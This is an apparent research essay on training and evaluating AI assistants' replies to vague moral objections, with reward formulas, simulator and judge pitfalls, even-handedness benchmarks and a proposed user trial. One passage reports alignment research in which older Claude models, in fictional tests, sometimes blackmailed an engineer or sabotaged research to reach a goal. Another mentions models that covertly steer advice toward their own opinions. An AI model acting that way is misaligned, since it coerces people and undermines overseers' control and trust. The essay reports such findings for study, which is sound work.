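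5. In a tie the direct answer wins, so that the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly.

The researchers trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on 1,960 factual questions, using F1, a score out of 100 that compares a model's answers with the expected ones. Models that never asked a question scored between 21 and 25. Models that always asked one scored between 28.3 and 30.9 when trained with a standard reward model based on single replies, and between 32.8 and 36.5 when trained with the new preferences.

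Models that could choose whether to ask scored lower, between 24.3 and 29.1, though they needed fewer turns. For one of the three, Zhang and colleagues also tried using a separate model trained to decide when to ask. It matched human labels of ambiguity more often, but the answers were slightly worse, as can happen when a model asks about a real ambiguity but can't use the reply.

The method could also work for the kidney sentence, with one simulated user for each of the four possible grounds. A direct reply about exploitation would address one of the four and score 0.25. The assistant could instead ask whether a sale would still be wrong if the seller were rich, then discuss exploitation with users who say no and the sale itself with users who say yes. This would address two of the four and score 0.5. The user worried about rich patients would also say yes and get the wrong reply, and the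 user with only an intuition probably would too. If the users were weighted by the invented figures, the question would score 0.75 and the best direct reply would score 0.45.

A program can check factual answers by matching them word for word, but it takes a judge, who can be wrong, to decide whether a reply addresses someone's moral objection. Zhang and colleagues also left out replies that cover several readings at once, and such a reply may be best when there are only two or three readings.

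The closest precedent in ethics is *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022), which collected about 33,000 clarifying questions from crowdworkers and trained a model to ask about moral situations. Training rewarded questions whose possible answers would change the verdict. If someone offers a cup of coffee, for example, asking who it was for is more useful than asking when they offered it, because the recipient could be a colleague or a toddler. For each question, the system generated one answer that would strengthen the initial verdict and one that would weaken it. The reward was the gap between the verdicts that Delphi, a moral-judgment model, gave with each answer added. Human raters could think of answers pushing in both directions for 44 percent of the questions, compared with 37 percent for a system that always asked why.

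For vague objections, the reward would have to depend on whether the answer changes what the assistant should say to this user. For example, the price a seller gets might well change an assistant's own verdict on kidney sales, but it makes no difference to a user who objects to selling kidneys at any price.

### Rewards from written principles

Developers can also reward a model for following a principle written in plain language. A grader model ranks several replies by how well they follow the principle, and training makes the highest-ranked replies more likely. A principle for restating and checking, also untested, might be "When I can't tell why someone thinks something is wrong, I offer my guess as a guess, and I don't argue against a reason they haven't given."

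Anthropic uses this approach for politics. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that Anthropic has trained models on written character traits since early 2024, using reinforcement learning to reward responses that come closer to them. One trait begins, "I try to discuss political topics as objectively and fairly as possible." Another has Claude answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. A third describes Claude's role as informing people without pushing them to challenge their perspectives. When a user asks for the best case for a view, Anthropic also wants Claude to be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test.

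Traits like these could help an assistant fairly describe the general case against kidney sales, but they would help less with identifying why a particular user objects. The evidence for their effect is also indirect. Anthropic tested finished models on paired prompts from opposing political sides, and the system prompt also included instructions to be even-handed, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the trait training.

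Claude also helps produce its own training data. Anthropic has it use the constitution to write conversations where the document might be relevant, draft responses and rank them. The company could extend this to vague moral claims fairly easily. But the same model might then write the hidden objection, play the user and judge the reply. If it had a mistaken idea of why people oppose kidney sales, no step would expose the mistake.

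### Rewarding the whole conversation

Zhang and colleagues look one exchange ahead, whereas *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rewards a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. The model drafts a reply, and a simulated user with a hidden goal continues the conversation from there several times. The reply's reward is the average score of those continuations. Each score is task success plus a judge's rating of how well the assistant engaged the user, minus a penalty for the amount of text. To save computing time, the simulation runs for only a few turns.

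In one of their coding examples, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply was a polished program that also removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another reply first asked what the user wanted. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the program higher, although it was wrong. The reward based on simulated continuations was higher for the questions, which led to a correct program. A steelman followed by a confident rebuttal has the same advantage over a question when a judge scores only the immediate reply.

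Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and report that its performance on document editing, coding and math tasks was on average 18.5 percent higher than that of the best untrained version. The absolute gains were modest, with accuracy on hard math problems, for example, rising from 12.5 to 16.5 percent. In a study of 201 people writing documents, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut time spent by 10.4 percent.

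The model also learned to ask for clarification when it shouldn't. On a separate set of questions, training raised the share of ambiguous questions on which it asked from 16 to 53 percent, but also raised the share of clear ones from about 10 to about 28 percent. An assistant trained only on vague moral claims could easily start asking users to clarify views they have already explained well.

CollabLLM's simulated users know what they want from the start, but *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who are still working it out. Each of these users has a tree of preferences that runs from vague to specific, such as from "animal" to "pet" to "cat". A user who has got as far as "pet" can't answer "What kind of pet?" but will recognize that they want a cat when the assistant suggests one or puts one in a draft. The reward counts newly discovered preferences and subtracts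 a penalty for long replies.

With these users, CollabLLM uncovered slightly fewer preferences than the model it started from, because it kept asking questions they couldn't answer. The best models trained by Kim and colleagues generally uncovered about 10 percent more than the strongest alternative. People noticed less of a difference in a study with 75 participants. Of those who used the new model, 84 percent rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80 percent for the untrained model, which is a difference of one person if the three groups were equal in size.

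This kind of simulator suits a user in the kidney example who has only an intuition, because it rewards the assistant for offering concrete cases when the user can't answer "Why?" It is also riskier for moral claims than for poems. Kim and colleagues assume that people discover preferences they were already disposed toward, but acknowledge that in practice people may construct them during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence. That influence is harmless when someone ends up with a cat in their poem, but a user who ends up objecting to exploitation may have replaced their own intuition with the assistant's argument, and the reward would count that as a success.

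### A worked reward

Whichever method a developer chooses, something has to decide which reply is better. A simple formula is:

reward = faithfulness + w × strength − added content − turn cost

Faithfulness is how closely the reply's account of the objection matches the hidden claim. Strength is the quality of the argument the reply addresses. Added content is anything the assistant attributes to the user without evidence, and turn cost is the burden of an extra exchange. The weight w reflects how much the developer cares about strength. All the scores here are invented.

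| Reply | Faithfulness | Strength | Added content | Turn cost | Reward at w = 1 | Reward at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as stated | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Steelman | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Restate and check | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.85 |

At w = 1, restating and checking scores highest, at 1.25. At w = 2, steelmanning scores highest, at 1.9, by a narrow margin. Answering as stated is best when w is below about 0.63, restating and checking is best between about 0.63 and 1.83, and steelmanning is best above that. So a developer who sets w has more or less chosen the policy, and can't tell from the training whether the choice was right.

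Reinforcement learning uses these scores to compare replies to the same message. At w = 1, the three rewards average about 1.12. The restate-and-check reply is 0.13 above that average, so training makes it more probable, while the steelman is 0.12 below and becomes less probable.

The same formula can give a direct answer the higher score when the user has already explained themselves. Suppose the user states the objection fully, and both a direct answer and a restatement score 0.95 for faithfulness and 0.6 for strength, with nothing added. At w = 1, the direct answer totals 1.55 and the restatement totals 1.45, because the restatement loses 0.1 for using an extra turn.

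The formula can also reward a reply that doesn't address the user's objection. An assistant could present the lender argument as something other opponents of kidney sales say, so that it attributes nothing to the user. If that raised faithfulness to 0.7 and cut added content to 0, the reply would score 1.6 at w = 1, higher than anything in the table. Yet a user who objects to the sale itself would still have received an answer to somebody else's objection. Adding a fifth term for whether the final reply addresses the hidden ground would fix this.

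### Simulators that agree too easily

Language models tend to be cooperative when they play users. If a simulated user said "Yes, exactly" to any reasonable restatement, and a developer measured faithfulness by that agreement, all three replies in the table might score 0.95. At w = 1, the steelman would then earn 1.45, restating and checking 1.35, and answering as stated 1.15. Training would produce an assistant that scored highly even though it often attributed claims to users that they hadn't made.

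Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant against different user simulators, and 283 people then compared the results on writing tasks. The copy trained against a model prompted to role-play a user was no better than the untrained assistant, winning 51 percent of comparisons. The copy trained against a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58 percent. On an automated benchmark, giving the role-playing model a personality, such as impatience, helped, but not enough to match the simulator that had learned from real messages. Using a larger model to play the user didn't help.

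CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, and people preferred the resulting assistant, so the approach can work. But a high score with such a simulator is weak evidence that an assistant will do well with people. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with role-playing simulators did well with those simulators but fell behind with more realistic ones.

People in the survey experiments described earlier often accepted wrong restatements, so a realistic simulator for moral objections would sometimes accept them too. The judge should compare the restatement with the hidden claim and give the simulator's approval little weight.

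*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) warns that a simulator rewarded for covering its task may put all the information in its first message. In the kidney example, it would open with the uncle, the gift and the principle, and the assistant would get no practice at handling a vague objection.

Making the simulated user more difficult doesn't automatically produce a better assistant either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) deleted part of simulated users' replies before they reached the assistant. Training on these cut replies served such users no better than training on complete ones. The comparison with vague objections is loose, however, because those users had already given the missing information, and asking again recovered little of it. The kidney user hasn't given a reason yet, so a good question may still get one.

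### Judges that prefer eloquence

The strength term depends on somebody's opinion of which argument is better, and a well-written argument can win on style. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, October 2026) describes an attempt to improve a model's moral judgment by rewarding good arguments. The researchers had a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, argue 156 dilemmas from four classic novels, each from five ethical standpoints. The model wrote eight arguments at a time and judged every pair itself, in both orders. Training then favored the winners.

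The model became more decisive. On ambiguous moral choices, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6 percent of cases, down from 14.3. But its judgment didn't improve. When it read both sides of an everyday conflict, it told each narrator they were in the right 44 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent before. It accepted users' framing somewhat more often, and it picked the right moral for 53.4 percent of fables, down from 56.5.

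Of the stylistic features the researchers measured, the reward most favored words such as "must" and "should," and the model used many more of them. Yet the judge had seemed reliable beforehand. When people clearly preferred one of two arguments, it agreed with them in 93 percent of the cases it could settle, though it did little better than chance when people were nearly evenly split. The researchers tested one small model and trained it once in each setup, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Still, a steelman policy would rely on the same kind of judge, and the model could easily restate a user's unease about kidney sales as a claim about what society must never allow.

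Pyatkin and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem. One of their comparison systems wrote many questions and kept the one with the highest score from Delphi. This system got higher Delphi scores than their trained model, but human raters found its questions less useful.

A developer could have the judge compare lists of premises instead of prose. That might reduce the advantage of a confident style, but it is also untested, and it would be unfair to objections that lose something when turned into a list.

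### The same opening in every reply

An assistant may also learn how to restate an objection without learning when to, and begin every reply with "It sounds like you're worried that." Supervised training seems especially likely to cause this. After supervised training alone, one of the models built by Kim and colleagues offered options or questions three turns in a row in 43 percent of the stretches they examined, when it should have been working on the draft. Further training on preferences produced a better balance.

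Reinforcement learning may not remove the phrase "It sounds like" once the model has learned it. A method that scores each reply against others for the same message can't penalize something they all do. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues saw this happen with length. They penalized answers that were longer than others in the same group, but the average answer still grew from 780 to 1,078 words because all the answers were getting longer together. Similarly, if eight sampled replies to the kidney sentence all begin with "It sounds like," none of them scores lower than the others for it. The developer could add a few replies without the phrase to each group for comparison. Adding messages that need no restatement would also help, provided the judge takes points off for the phrase.

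### Carrying the behavior over to other topics

Training records can't cover every moral objection, so an assistant trained on objections about kidneys, lying and adultery must also handle ones about surrogacy or zoos. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied which training generalizes, though for a very different problem. In fictional tests, older Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged research to reach a goal. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations reduced such misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good reasons for the behavior, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

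Training on conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well with about one twenty-eighth of the text. It also did better on a broader audit, even though the conversations didn't resemble the tests. Claude produced the conversations by writing and revising the users' requests, drafting responses, then reviewing each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewriting the response. That last rewrite mattered most, since the misbehavior rate was 19 percent without it and about 1 percent with it.

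For the kidney sentence, this favours training the assistant on replies that explain why it is checking. One might read, "I'd answer differently depending on whether the problem is that sellers are poor or that it's a sale at all, so tell me if I've picked the wrong one." A reviewing model could then rewrite any draft that argued against a reason the user hadn't given. It is unknown whether this would work. A conversational habit that suits some messages and annoys people in others may be harder to teach than a clear-cut behaviour such as refusing to blackmail someone.

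The reasons a model has already absorbed can also change what it learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written specification of how they should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models could then adopt different values from identical alignment training, depending on which specification their documents had discussed. The same restate-and-check examples might therefore teach one model that people have the final word on what they meant, and another that people are easier to persuade after a polite question, even though both could give the same reply to the kidney sentence.

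## How each behaviour could be evaluated

Evaluators need several separate measures, because a single overall score for each conversation doesn't show whether an assistant stated the wrong objection clearly or stated the right one and then had nothing useful to say about it. For most of these measures, they also need test messages whose full claim they already know, like the training records with a hidden ground.

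### What to measure and who can judge it

| Measure | What it covers | Who judges | How the judge can err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | How much of the known claim the restatement gets right | A person or model that can read the claim | Accepts a hazy restatement because nothing in it contradicts the claim |
| Added content | Anything the assistant attributes to the user that the user's words don't support | A judge who sees only the conversation | Treats a familiar reason as if the user had given it |
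| Strength | How well the argument that the assistant answers survives objections | People who know the debate, or a model tested against them | Prefers fluent or emphatic writing |
| Usefulness | Whether the answer bears on the user's own objection and helps them think about it | The user, and a judge who can read the claim | The user may reward agreement, and the judge may undervalue sympathy |
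| Needless restating or asking | Checks that made no difference to the answer | A judge who compares the answers that different user replies would produce | Overlooks users who simply liked being consulted |
| Drift | Later changes in the user's verdict, ground or certainty | Coders who compare the user's statements without knowing which policy the assistant followed | Mistake a clearer wording for a new ground |

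An evaluator can score recovery and added content by breaking the claim and the restatement into single assertions. *PluralEval*, a benchmark described in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), similarly extracts individual opinions from crowd discussions, groups those that are alike, and uses a model to judge which groups an answer expresses.

Suppose the kidney user's full claim has four parts: payment is wrong, the reason is that body parts aren't for sale, covering expenses is fine, and better terms wouldn't help. The assistant writes, "You think payment is wrong because it exploits the poor, and you'd keep the ban." This recovers one of the four parts and adds two claims the user didn't make. "You think it's wrong to pay people for their kidneys" also recovers one part but adds nothing. Because the two replies score the same on recovery, the evaluator should report additions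 as well. The evaluator should also report separately whether the restatement gets the user's reason right, because one that gets the expenses right and the reason wrong will lead to the wrong answer.

The two measures use different evidence. If the assistant tells this user "you think body parts aren't for sale," recovery goes up. But the kidney sentence doesn't support that ground, so the restatement still counts as added content unless the assistant marked it as a guess. This is sensible because the assistant guessed correctly by luck, and it will say the same thing to the next user, who may be thinking about poor sellers.

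Replies that cover several readings are harder to score. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses OP-Bench, a set of 60 questions with opinions that people wrote in their own words. The original judge estimated whether a user would feel that the entire response represented their view. The researchers changed the judge to check whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches the user's. A conditional answer to the kidney sentence, with one part about sellers and one about the sale itself, would probably fail the original test and pass the new one. A reply that listed ten possible grounds would probably pass the new test too, so an evaluator using this looser standard should also count how many readings the reply offers.

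*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between covering a range of views, representing one specified view faithfully, and matching how common each view is. A model can do well at one and badly at another. For a single user, the relevant measure is faithfulness. The paper also warns that a model can respond to extra information about a person without representing that person correctly. If the user mentions an uncle who would have been insulted by an offer of money, the evaluator has to check both that the restatement changes and that it changes in the right direction.

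Judging an argument's strength requires setting style aside, which the small Gemma model trained on its own verdicts could not do. A developer could first test its judge on arguments that people have already scored. *Debatable Intelligence*, by Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, compares model judges with human ones on more than 600 annotated debate speeches, which could be used for this test. The developer could then give the judge pairs of kidney arguments with the same premises, one in plain prose and one in stirring prose, to check whether it prefers the stirring version because of its style.

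Users seem to be poor judges of whether an answer included their view. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans how far they approved of AI answers on 20 controversial issues, and whether each answer was biased, was fair, summarized the issue and included their own view. The ratings correlated so strongly that the researchers treat them as measuring one attitude. A user in the kidney example who says the assistant included their view may mostly mean that they liked the reply.

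The written comments in that study are more informative. People who strongly disliked an answer complained that it ignored their concerns, recited generic talking points, or applied cost-benefit analysis to moral problems, which felt dehumanizing. A user who objects to selling body parts might make that last complaint after receiving a paragraph on transplant waiting lists. To measure usefulness, an evaluator could therefore ask users to write down the best reply to their objection and say why they accept or reject it. Someone who learned from the conversation should be able to do this, whether or not they enjoyed it.

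Needless asking is easier to detect with simulated users. The evaluator reruns the conversation with different replies to the assistant's question. If the assistant gives essentially the same answer whatever reason the user gives for objecting, either the question was needless or the assistant ignored the reply, and a reader can usually tell which. The test set, like the training data, needs plenty of messages from users who have already explained their objection.

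For drift, the evaluator should record how hard the assistant pushed as well as how far the user's view moved. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), a paper about models that covertly steer advice toward their own opinions, includes instructions for a judge that scores the stance a reply takes. The judge must distinguish explaining a position from endorsing it, and must not treat the user's stance as the assistant's. These instructions would suit most replies to the kidney sentence, but they also require the judge to work out what "your view" means from the reply's own restatement. If an assistant wrongly restated the objection as exploitation and then wrote "your view has real force," the judge would record support for exploitation, and the score would not show that the reply did not address the user's actual objection. The evaluator should therefore also give the judge the known claim.

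### Two hundred messages with known claims

In a hypothetical evaluation that relies on users' approval, an assistant receives 200 vague messages from people who have privately recorded their full claims. It restates each objection and asks the user whether the restatement is correct.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct restatement | 145 | 5 | 150 |
| Wrong restatement | 30 | 20 | 50 |
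| Total | 175 | 25 | 200 |

Users accept 175 of the 200 restatements (87.5 percent), but only 150 (75 percent) are correct, so the acceptance rate overstates accuracy by 12.5 points. About one in six accepted restatements is wrong (30 of 175), and the assistant goes on to answer those with the user's apparent approval. Of the 25 rejections, 20 are justified.

Checking with users still helps. If the assistant corrects all 20 of the mistakes that users catch and doesn't spoil the 5 correct restatements they reject, it understands 170 users correctly, or 85 percent. To do better, it would need a check that catches some of the other 30 mistakes.

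Ranking assistants by acceptance rate can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose a second assistant writes warmer and vaguer restatements. It gets 130 of the 200 right, and users accept 128 of those and 58 of the 70 wrong ones. Its acceptance rate is 93 percent but its accuracy is 65 percent, so a developer who compared the two assistants by acceptance would release the less accurate one.

In ordinary use nobody has recorded the user's claim, so acceptance may be all that a developer can observe. The test makes it possible to correct the figure. Users accepted 96.7 percent of correct restatements and 60 percent of wrong ones, so:

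accuracy = (acceptance − 0.60) ÷ (0.967 − 0.60)

An acceptance rate of 87.5 percent correctly gives an accuracy of 75 percent. An acceptance rate of 80 percent in ordinary use would give an estimated accuracy of about 55 percent.

This correction is fragile. The 60 percent comes from only 50 wrong restatements, so the true rate could easily be 50 or 70 percent, which would change the estimate for ordinary use to 64 or 38 percent. The correction also assumes that ordinary users are as careful as people in a test, and they are probably less so. The developer should collect many more wrong restatements, if necessary by planting some and telling participants afterward.

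### An Ideological Turing Test for restatements

*The Ideological Turing Test* quotes Bryan Caplan's original proposal, in which Caplan, a libertarian, would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a similar experiment, in which members of each party posed as members of the other and judges from both parties tried to identify the impostors.

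A restatement is only a sentence or two, so a comparison of short texts can replace the hour of questions:

1. The evaluator recruits people who think it's wrong to pay for kidneys and sorts them by ground. Those who object to the sale itself go in one group, and those who worry about poor sellers in another.
2. One member of a group writes a vague message, and the assistant restates the objection after whatever conversation its policy allows.
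3. A second member of that group, whose full claim is similar, writes their own objection at about the same length.
4. Other members see the two texts in random order, without labels, and pick the one that a fellow holder wrote.
5. They also say, for each text, whether they would accept it as a statement of their own view.

If the judges pick correctly about half the time, they can't tell the assistant from someone who shares their view. The sorting in the first step is essential because, in a mixed group of opponents, a polished statement about exploitation might pass easily even if the person who wrote the vague message was thinking of something else.

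With 200 independent judgments, chance alone can move the result by about 7 points either way, so a score of 52 percent would be encouraging but wouldn't prove that the texts are indistinguishable. Judges may also spot the assistant by its punctuation, or by an argument more careful than the ones their friends use, and neither clue has much to do with whether it understood the view. Recording whether judges accept each text helps, because they can recognize a machine's prose and still agree with all of it. But judges are also more likely to accept a well-written text, as in the British study of AI-assisted paragraphs.

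The evaluator should add a restatement of the objection written by someone who supports payment for kidneys, to measure how well an ordinary opponent does. A team at the University of Sheffield recruited 1,200 people in the UK from both sides of three disputes and asked them for reasons for and against their own position. People on the other side then rated those reasons. PsyPost reports pass rates of 64 percent for arguments about Brexit and 71 percent for arguments about veganism, and neither side of a dispute did better than the other. An assistant with a similar pass rate on kidney sales would do about as well as a person who disagrees with the user.

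Direct results for language models are scarce. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to pass the test, but the evaluation it published alongside that goal in 2025 measures something else. Stray and colleagues came closer. They had GPT-5.4 write answers from each side's perspective, then asked people on that side to rate how much they approved, on a scale where 0.75 means "agree." Conservatives gave the conservative answers 0.74 on average, and liberals gave the liberal answers 0.75. People on the opposite side gave them less than 0.5.

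So a 2026 model can write a case that the people it speaks for will generally endorse. This task is easier than the full test, because participants didn't compare the answers with ones written by their own side and weren't asked to detect an impostor. The model also knew which side it was writing for. With the kidney sentence, an assistant knows the user's side from the first message but still has to work out the reason behind the objection.

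### Anthropic's paired prompts

The best-documented automated test of fairness toward opposing views is the one Anthropic published in November 2025. It consists of 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 political topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories, jokes and analysis. The prompts in each pair make similar requests from opposite sides. For example, one asks for an essay defending Democratic health policy and the other for an essay defending Republican health policy.

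Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers for even-handedness and recorded how often they acknowledged opposing perspectives and how often the model refused. Even-handedness means helping both sides with similar depth, engagement and evidence. A model scores badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

| When Anthropic reported the scores | Even-handedness |
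|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% |
| Earlier in 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 96%, Claude Opus 4.7 95% |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 98.3%, Claude Mythos 5 94.9% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, 99% each |

In the first round, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 percent of answers, and the other models with published figures did so in 31 to 35 percent. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9 percent.

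The rows aren't strictly comparable. The models in the first round ran with different settings, and only some had a system prompt. The September figures come from tests without a system prompt, reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which also reports that routine updates to the evaluation have shifted earlier models' results. Mythos 5.1 gained mainly on humorous political stories and on requests to convince the user of a position. Its refusal rate was 2.1 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for Mythos 5.

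Anthropic's October score of 99 percent for even-handedness is harder to interpret. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on a machine-run news site, found no information on how many pairs were tested, who or what graded them, or the margin of error. The site ran its own test of 36 mirror-image prompt pairs, and a judge from another company rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. These results are consistent with a high score, but 36 pairs are too few to confirm 99 percent. A model that treated the two sides unequally in 1 pair out of 30 would still have about a 30 percent chance of passing all 36.

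Anthropic also checked its grader, Sonnet 4.5, against two other models. On individual pairs, it agreed with GPT-5 about even-handedness 92 percent of the time and with Opus 4.1 94 percent. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85 percent of the time. But high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every pair passes. Two graders who each passed 90 percent of pairs at random would agree on 82 percent of them.

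The disagreements are more useful here. Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a subsample of 250 prompts, and the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but never did what the prompt asked, for example by saying that the issue is complex and people see it differently. It also passed some pairs in which both answers helped but one was clearly better argued, while Claude marked such pairs down.

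An assistant could easily restate one user's vague objection with care and tell another user that thoughtful people disagree. A lenient grader would accept both as courteous replies.

### Equally vague objections from opposite sides

To adapt the method, an evaluator would replace the requests with bare moral claims. They could pair the kidney sentence with "It's just not right to stop people from selling a kidney." A user who says this may think that people own their bodies, that the ban lets patients die, or that it's unfair for everyone in the operating room to get paid except the donor.

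Anthropic's prompts mostly tell the model what to write, whereas here the assistant has to decide whether to restate the objection at all, so the grader has more to compare:

- whether each user got a restatement, a question or an immediate rebuttal
- how much of each known claim the assistant recovered, and how much it added
- how strong an argument it built for each side before answering
- whether it made one user sound more certain or more emotional than the other

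The paired messages have to be equally vague, and matching their wording doesn't guarantee that, so a group of human readers should first try to guess the reason behind each objection. Suppose, in an invented test with 100 pairs, the assistant correctly restates 78 of the objections to payment and 64 of the objections to the ban. If the readers correctly guessed 60 and 46 of the reasons, the 14-point gap comes from differences in the messages rather than favoritism, because the assistant outperformed the readers by 18 points on both sides.

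The evaluator also has to know how much the assistant's responses vary by chance. In the Reddit experiments, models changed about 8 percent of their verdicts when they judged the same post again. Sending each kidney message several times gives a baseline for this variation, and only a larger difference between the sides deserves attention.

The paired test is a good way to catch favoritism, but it has to be used with the recovery score because an assistant can treat both sides equally badly. An assistant that misrepresents half the users on each side would show no gap, and one that silently strengthens everyone's objection would probably look very fair. The test also has to run for more than one exchange. Anthropic's version grades a single answer to a single prompt, so it would end before a user could reply to "Is that it, or does something else bother you?"

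The pairs should also include emotionally charged messages. Stray and colleagues took their prompts from Reddit posts that ranged from neutral to strongly partisan, and people approved significantly less of the answers to charged prompts. An assistant that restates "It's just not right" faithfully may do worse with "It's sick that anyone defends this."

### When graders agree with each other and people don't

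Automated graders can process thousands of pairs overnight, but their agreement with each other is weak evidence that they agree with people. In 2025, Sean Westwood and colleagues instead showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics and collected about 180,000 judgments of which way the answers slanted. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. One widely used model seemed to lean left on 24 of the 30 topics.

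In the same study, language models were poor at predicting whether a person would find another model's answer biased. So graders from two companies can agree on 92 percent of pairs and still miss something that readers notice, perhaps because the graders learned from similar text.

Some of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different things. Anthropic's graders compare the help a model gives to two opposed requests, while Westwood's participants judged how answers came across. A model could write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean left when someone asks a plain question. Readers' impressions of bias can also be wrong, since a reader who dislikes an accurate answer may call it slanted. An impression of slant is harder to dismiss when it comes from readers whom the slant would favor.

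Westwood and colleagues reduced the perceived slant of models' political answers simply by instructing the models to be more neutral, apparently because the models then used more ambivalent words. This is useful for political answers, but a similar effect could distort this evaluation. An assistant could make its restatements seem fairer by adding "perhaps" and "some would say" without getting any better at identifying why the user objects to kidney sales.

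Models could reasonably grade every conversation while people, including some on each side of the issue, grade a random sample. Where the model and human grades disagree, the evaluator should read the conversations before trusting either. The most useful human judge of whether a restatement added content is the person who made the original claim, because they can compare the restatement with the claim they recorded earlier, though they may still be too generous.

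### A trial with real users

None of these tests can settle how the policies affect people over time. That would take a randomized trial, and nobody seems to have run one on responses to vague moral objections.

At least a week before any conversation, participants would answer a private survey about a dozen moral controversies, including kidney sales. For each, they would give their verdict and their reason in their own words, say how sure they are and whether they want a law, and judge a few test cases, such as the millionaire who sells a kidney for fun. "I don't have a reason, it just seems wrong" would be an acceptable answer. The assistant would never see any of this. Covering many topics makes it harder for participants to guess which one matters, and the delay makes them less likely to repeat their survey answers word for word.

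Participants would later open a chat about one of the practices they had called wrong and type their objection as they would to a friend. The trial would randomly assign each participant to an assistant that steelmans the objection and answers it, one that answers it as worded, or one that restates it and checks the restatement with the user before answering. A fourth group would chat about something unrelated, to measure how much opinions change on their own. All three assistants should be the same model, given the same facts about each topic but different instructions. The trial should randomise participants separately within each recorded ground for objecting, so that one assistant doesn't happen to get most of the users who object to selling body parts.

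The analysis should keep every participant in their assigned group, even if the assistant didn't follow its policy. Otherwise the trial would compare only the conversations in which the assistant did follow it, and a policy that a model can't follow reliably would look better than it is.

Right after the chat, participants would say whether they felt understood and whether the answer helped, then judge the test cases again. Coders who can't tell which group a participant was in would score recovery and added content against the survey. They would score the assistant's final answer as well as any restatement, because an assistant that answers the words as given may not restate the objection.

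A month later, participants would explain their view again without seeing the old conversation. A change of mind would not in itself be a failure, since a good argument should sometimes persuade people. The evaluator should look for users who now give a reason that the assistant introduced, and ask them what their reason was before the chat. A user who answers "I used to think it was about selling body parts, but the point about lenders persuaded me" has learned something. If a user recorded that same objection before the chat but now answers "I was always worried about exploitation", they have probably lost track of their own view. They may be entirely sincere, as the choice-blindness experiments would predict.

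Suppose 20 percent of users under one policy and 10 percent under another end up with a ground that came from the assistant. A trial like this would need about 265 people per group at the follow-up to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, allowing for three comparisons between policies. If a quarter of participants dropped out, it would have to start with about 350 per group, or 1,400 in all.

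People who have written down their reason in the private survey may notice a wrong restatement that they would otherwise have missed, so the trial could make every policy look safer than it is. To estimate this effect, the researchers could have some participants skip the questions about reasons and give only their verdicts. If those participants accept noticeably more restatements than the rest, the survey has made the others more alert.

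Volunteers may also differ from people who use an assistant on their own. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzes 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75 percent of US conversations in Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01 percent involved someone asking who or what to vote for. People mostly wanted information to help them reach their own conclusions. A trial that recruits participants to argue about ethics would attract more combative people, few of whom would be venting about something they had just read. The researchers could partly correct for this by letting participants start the chat at any time during the week, and by recording whether they had wanted an argument, information or sympathy.

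At the end, the researchers should show each participant their original statement beside the latest one and ask which they now endorse. They owe at least this to anyone whose objection the assistant replaced. The answers would also show whether participants regard the change as their own, which is the one judgment coders can't make for them.
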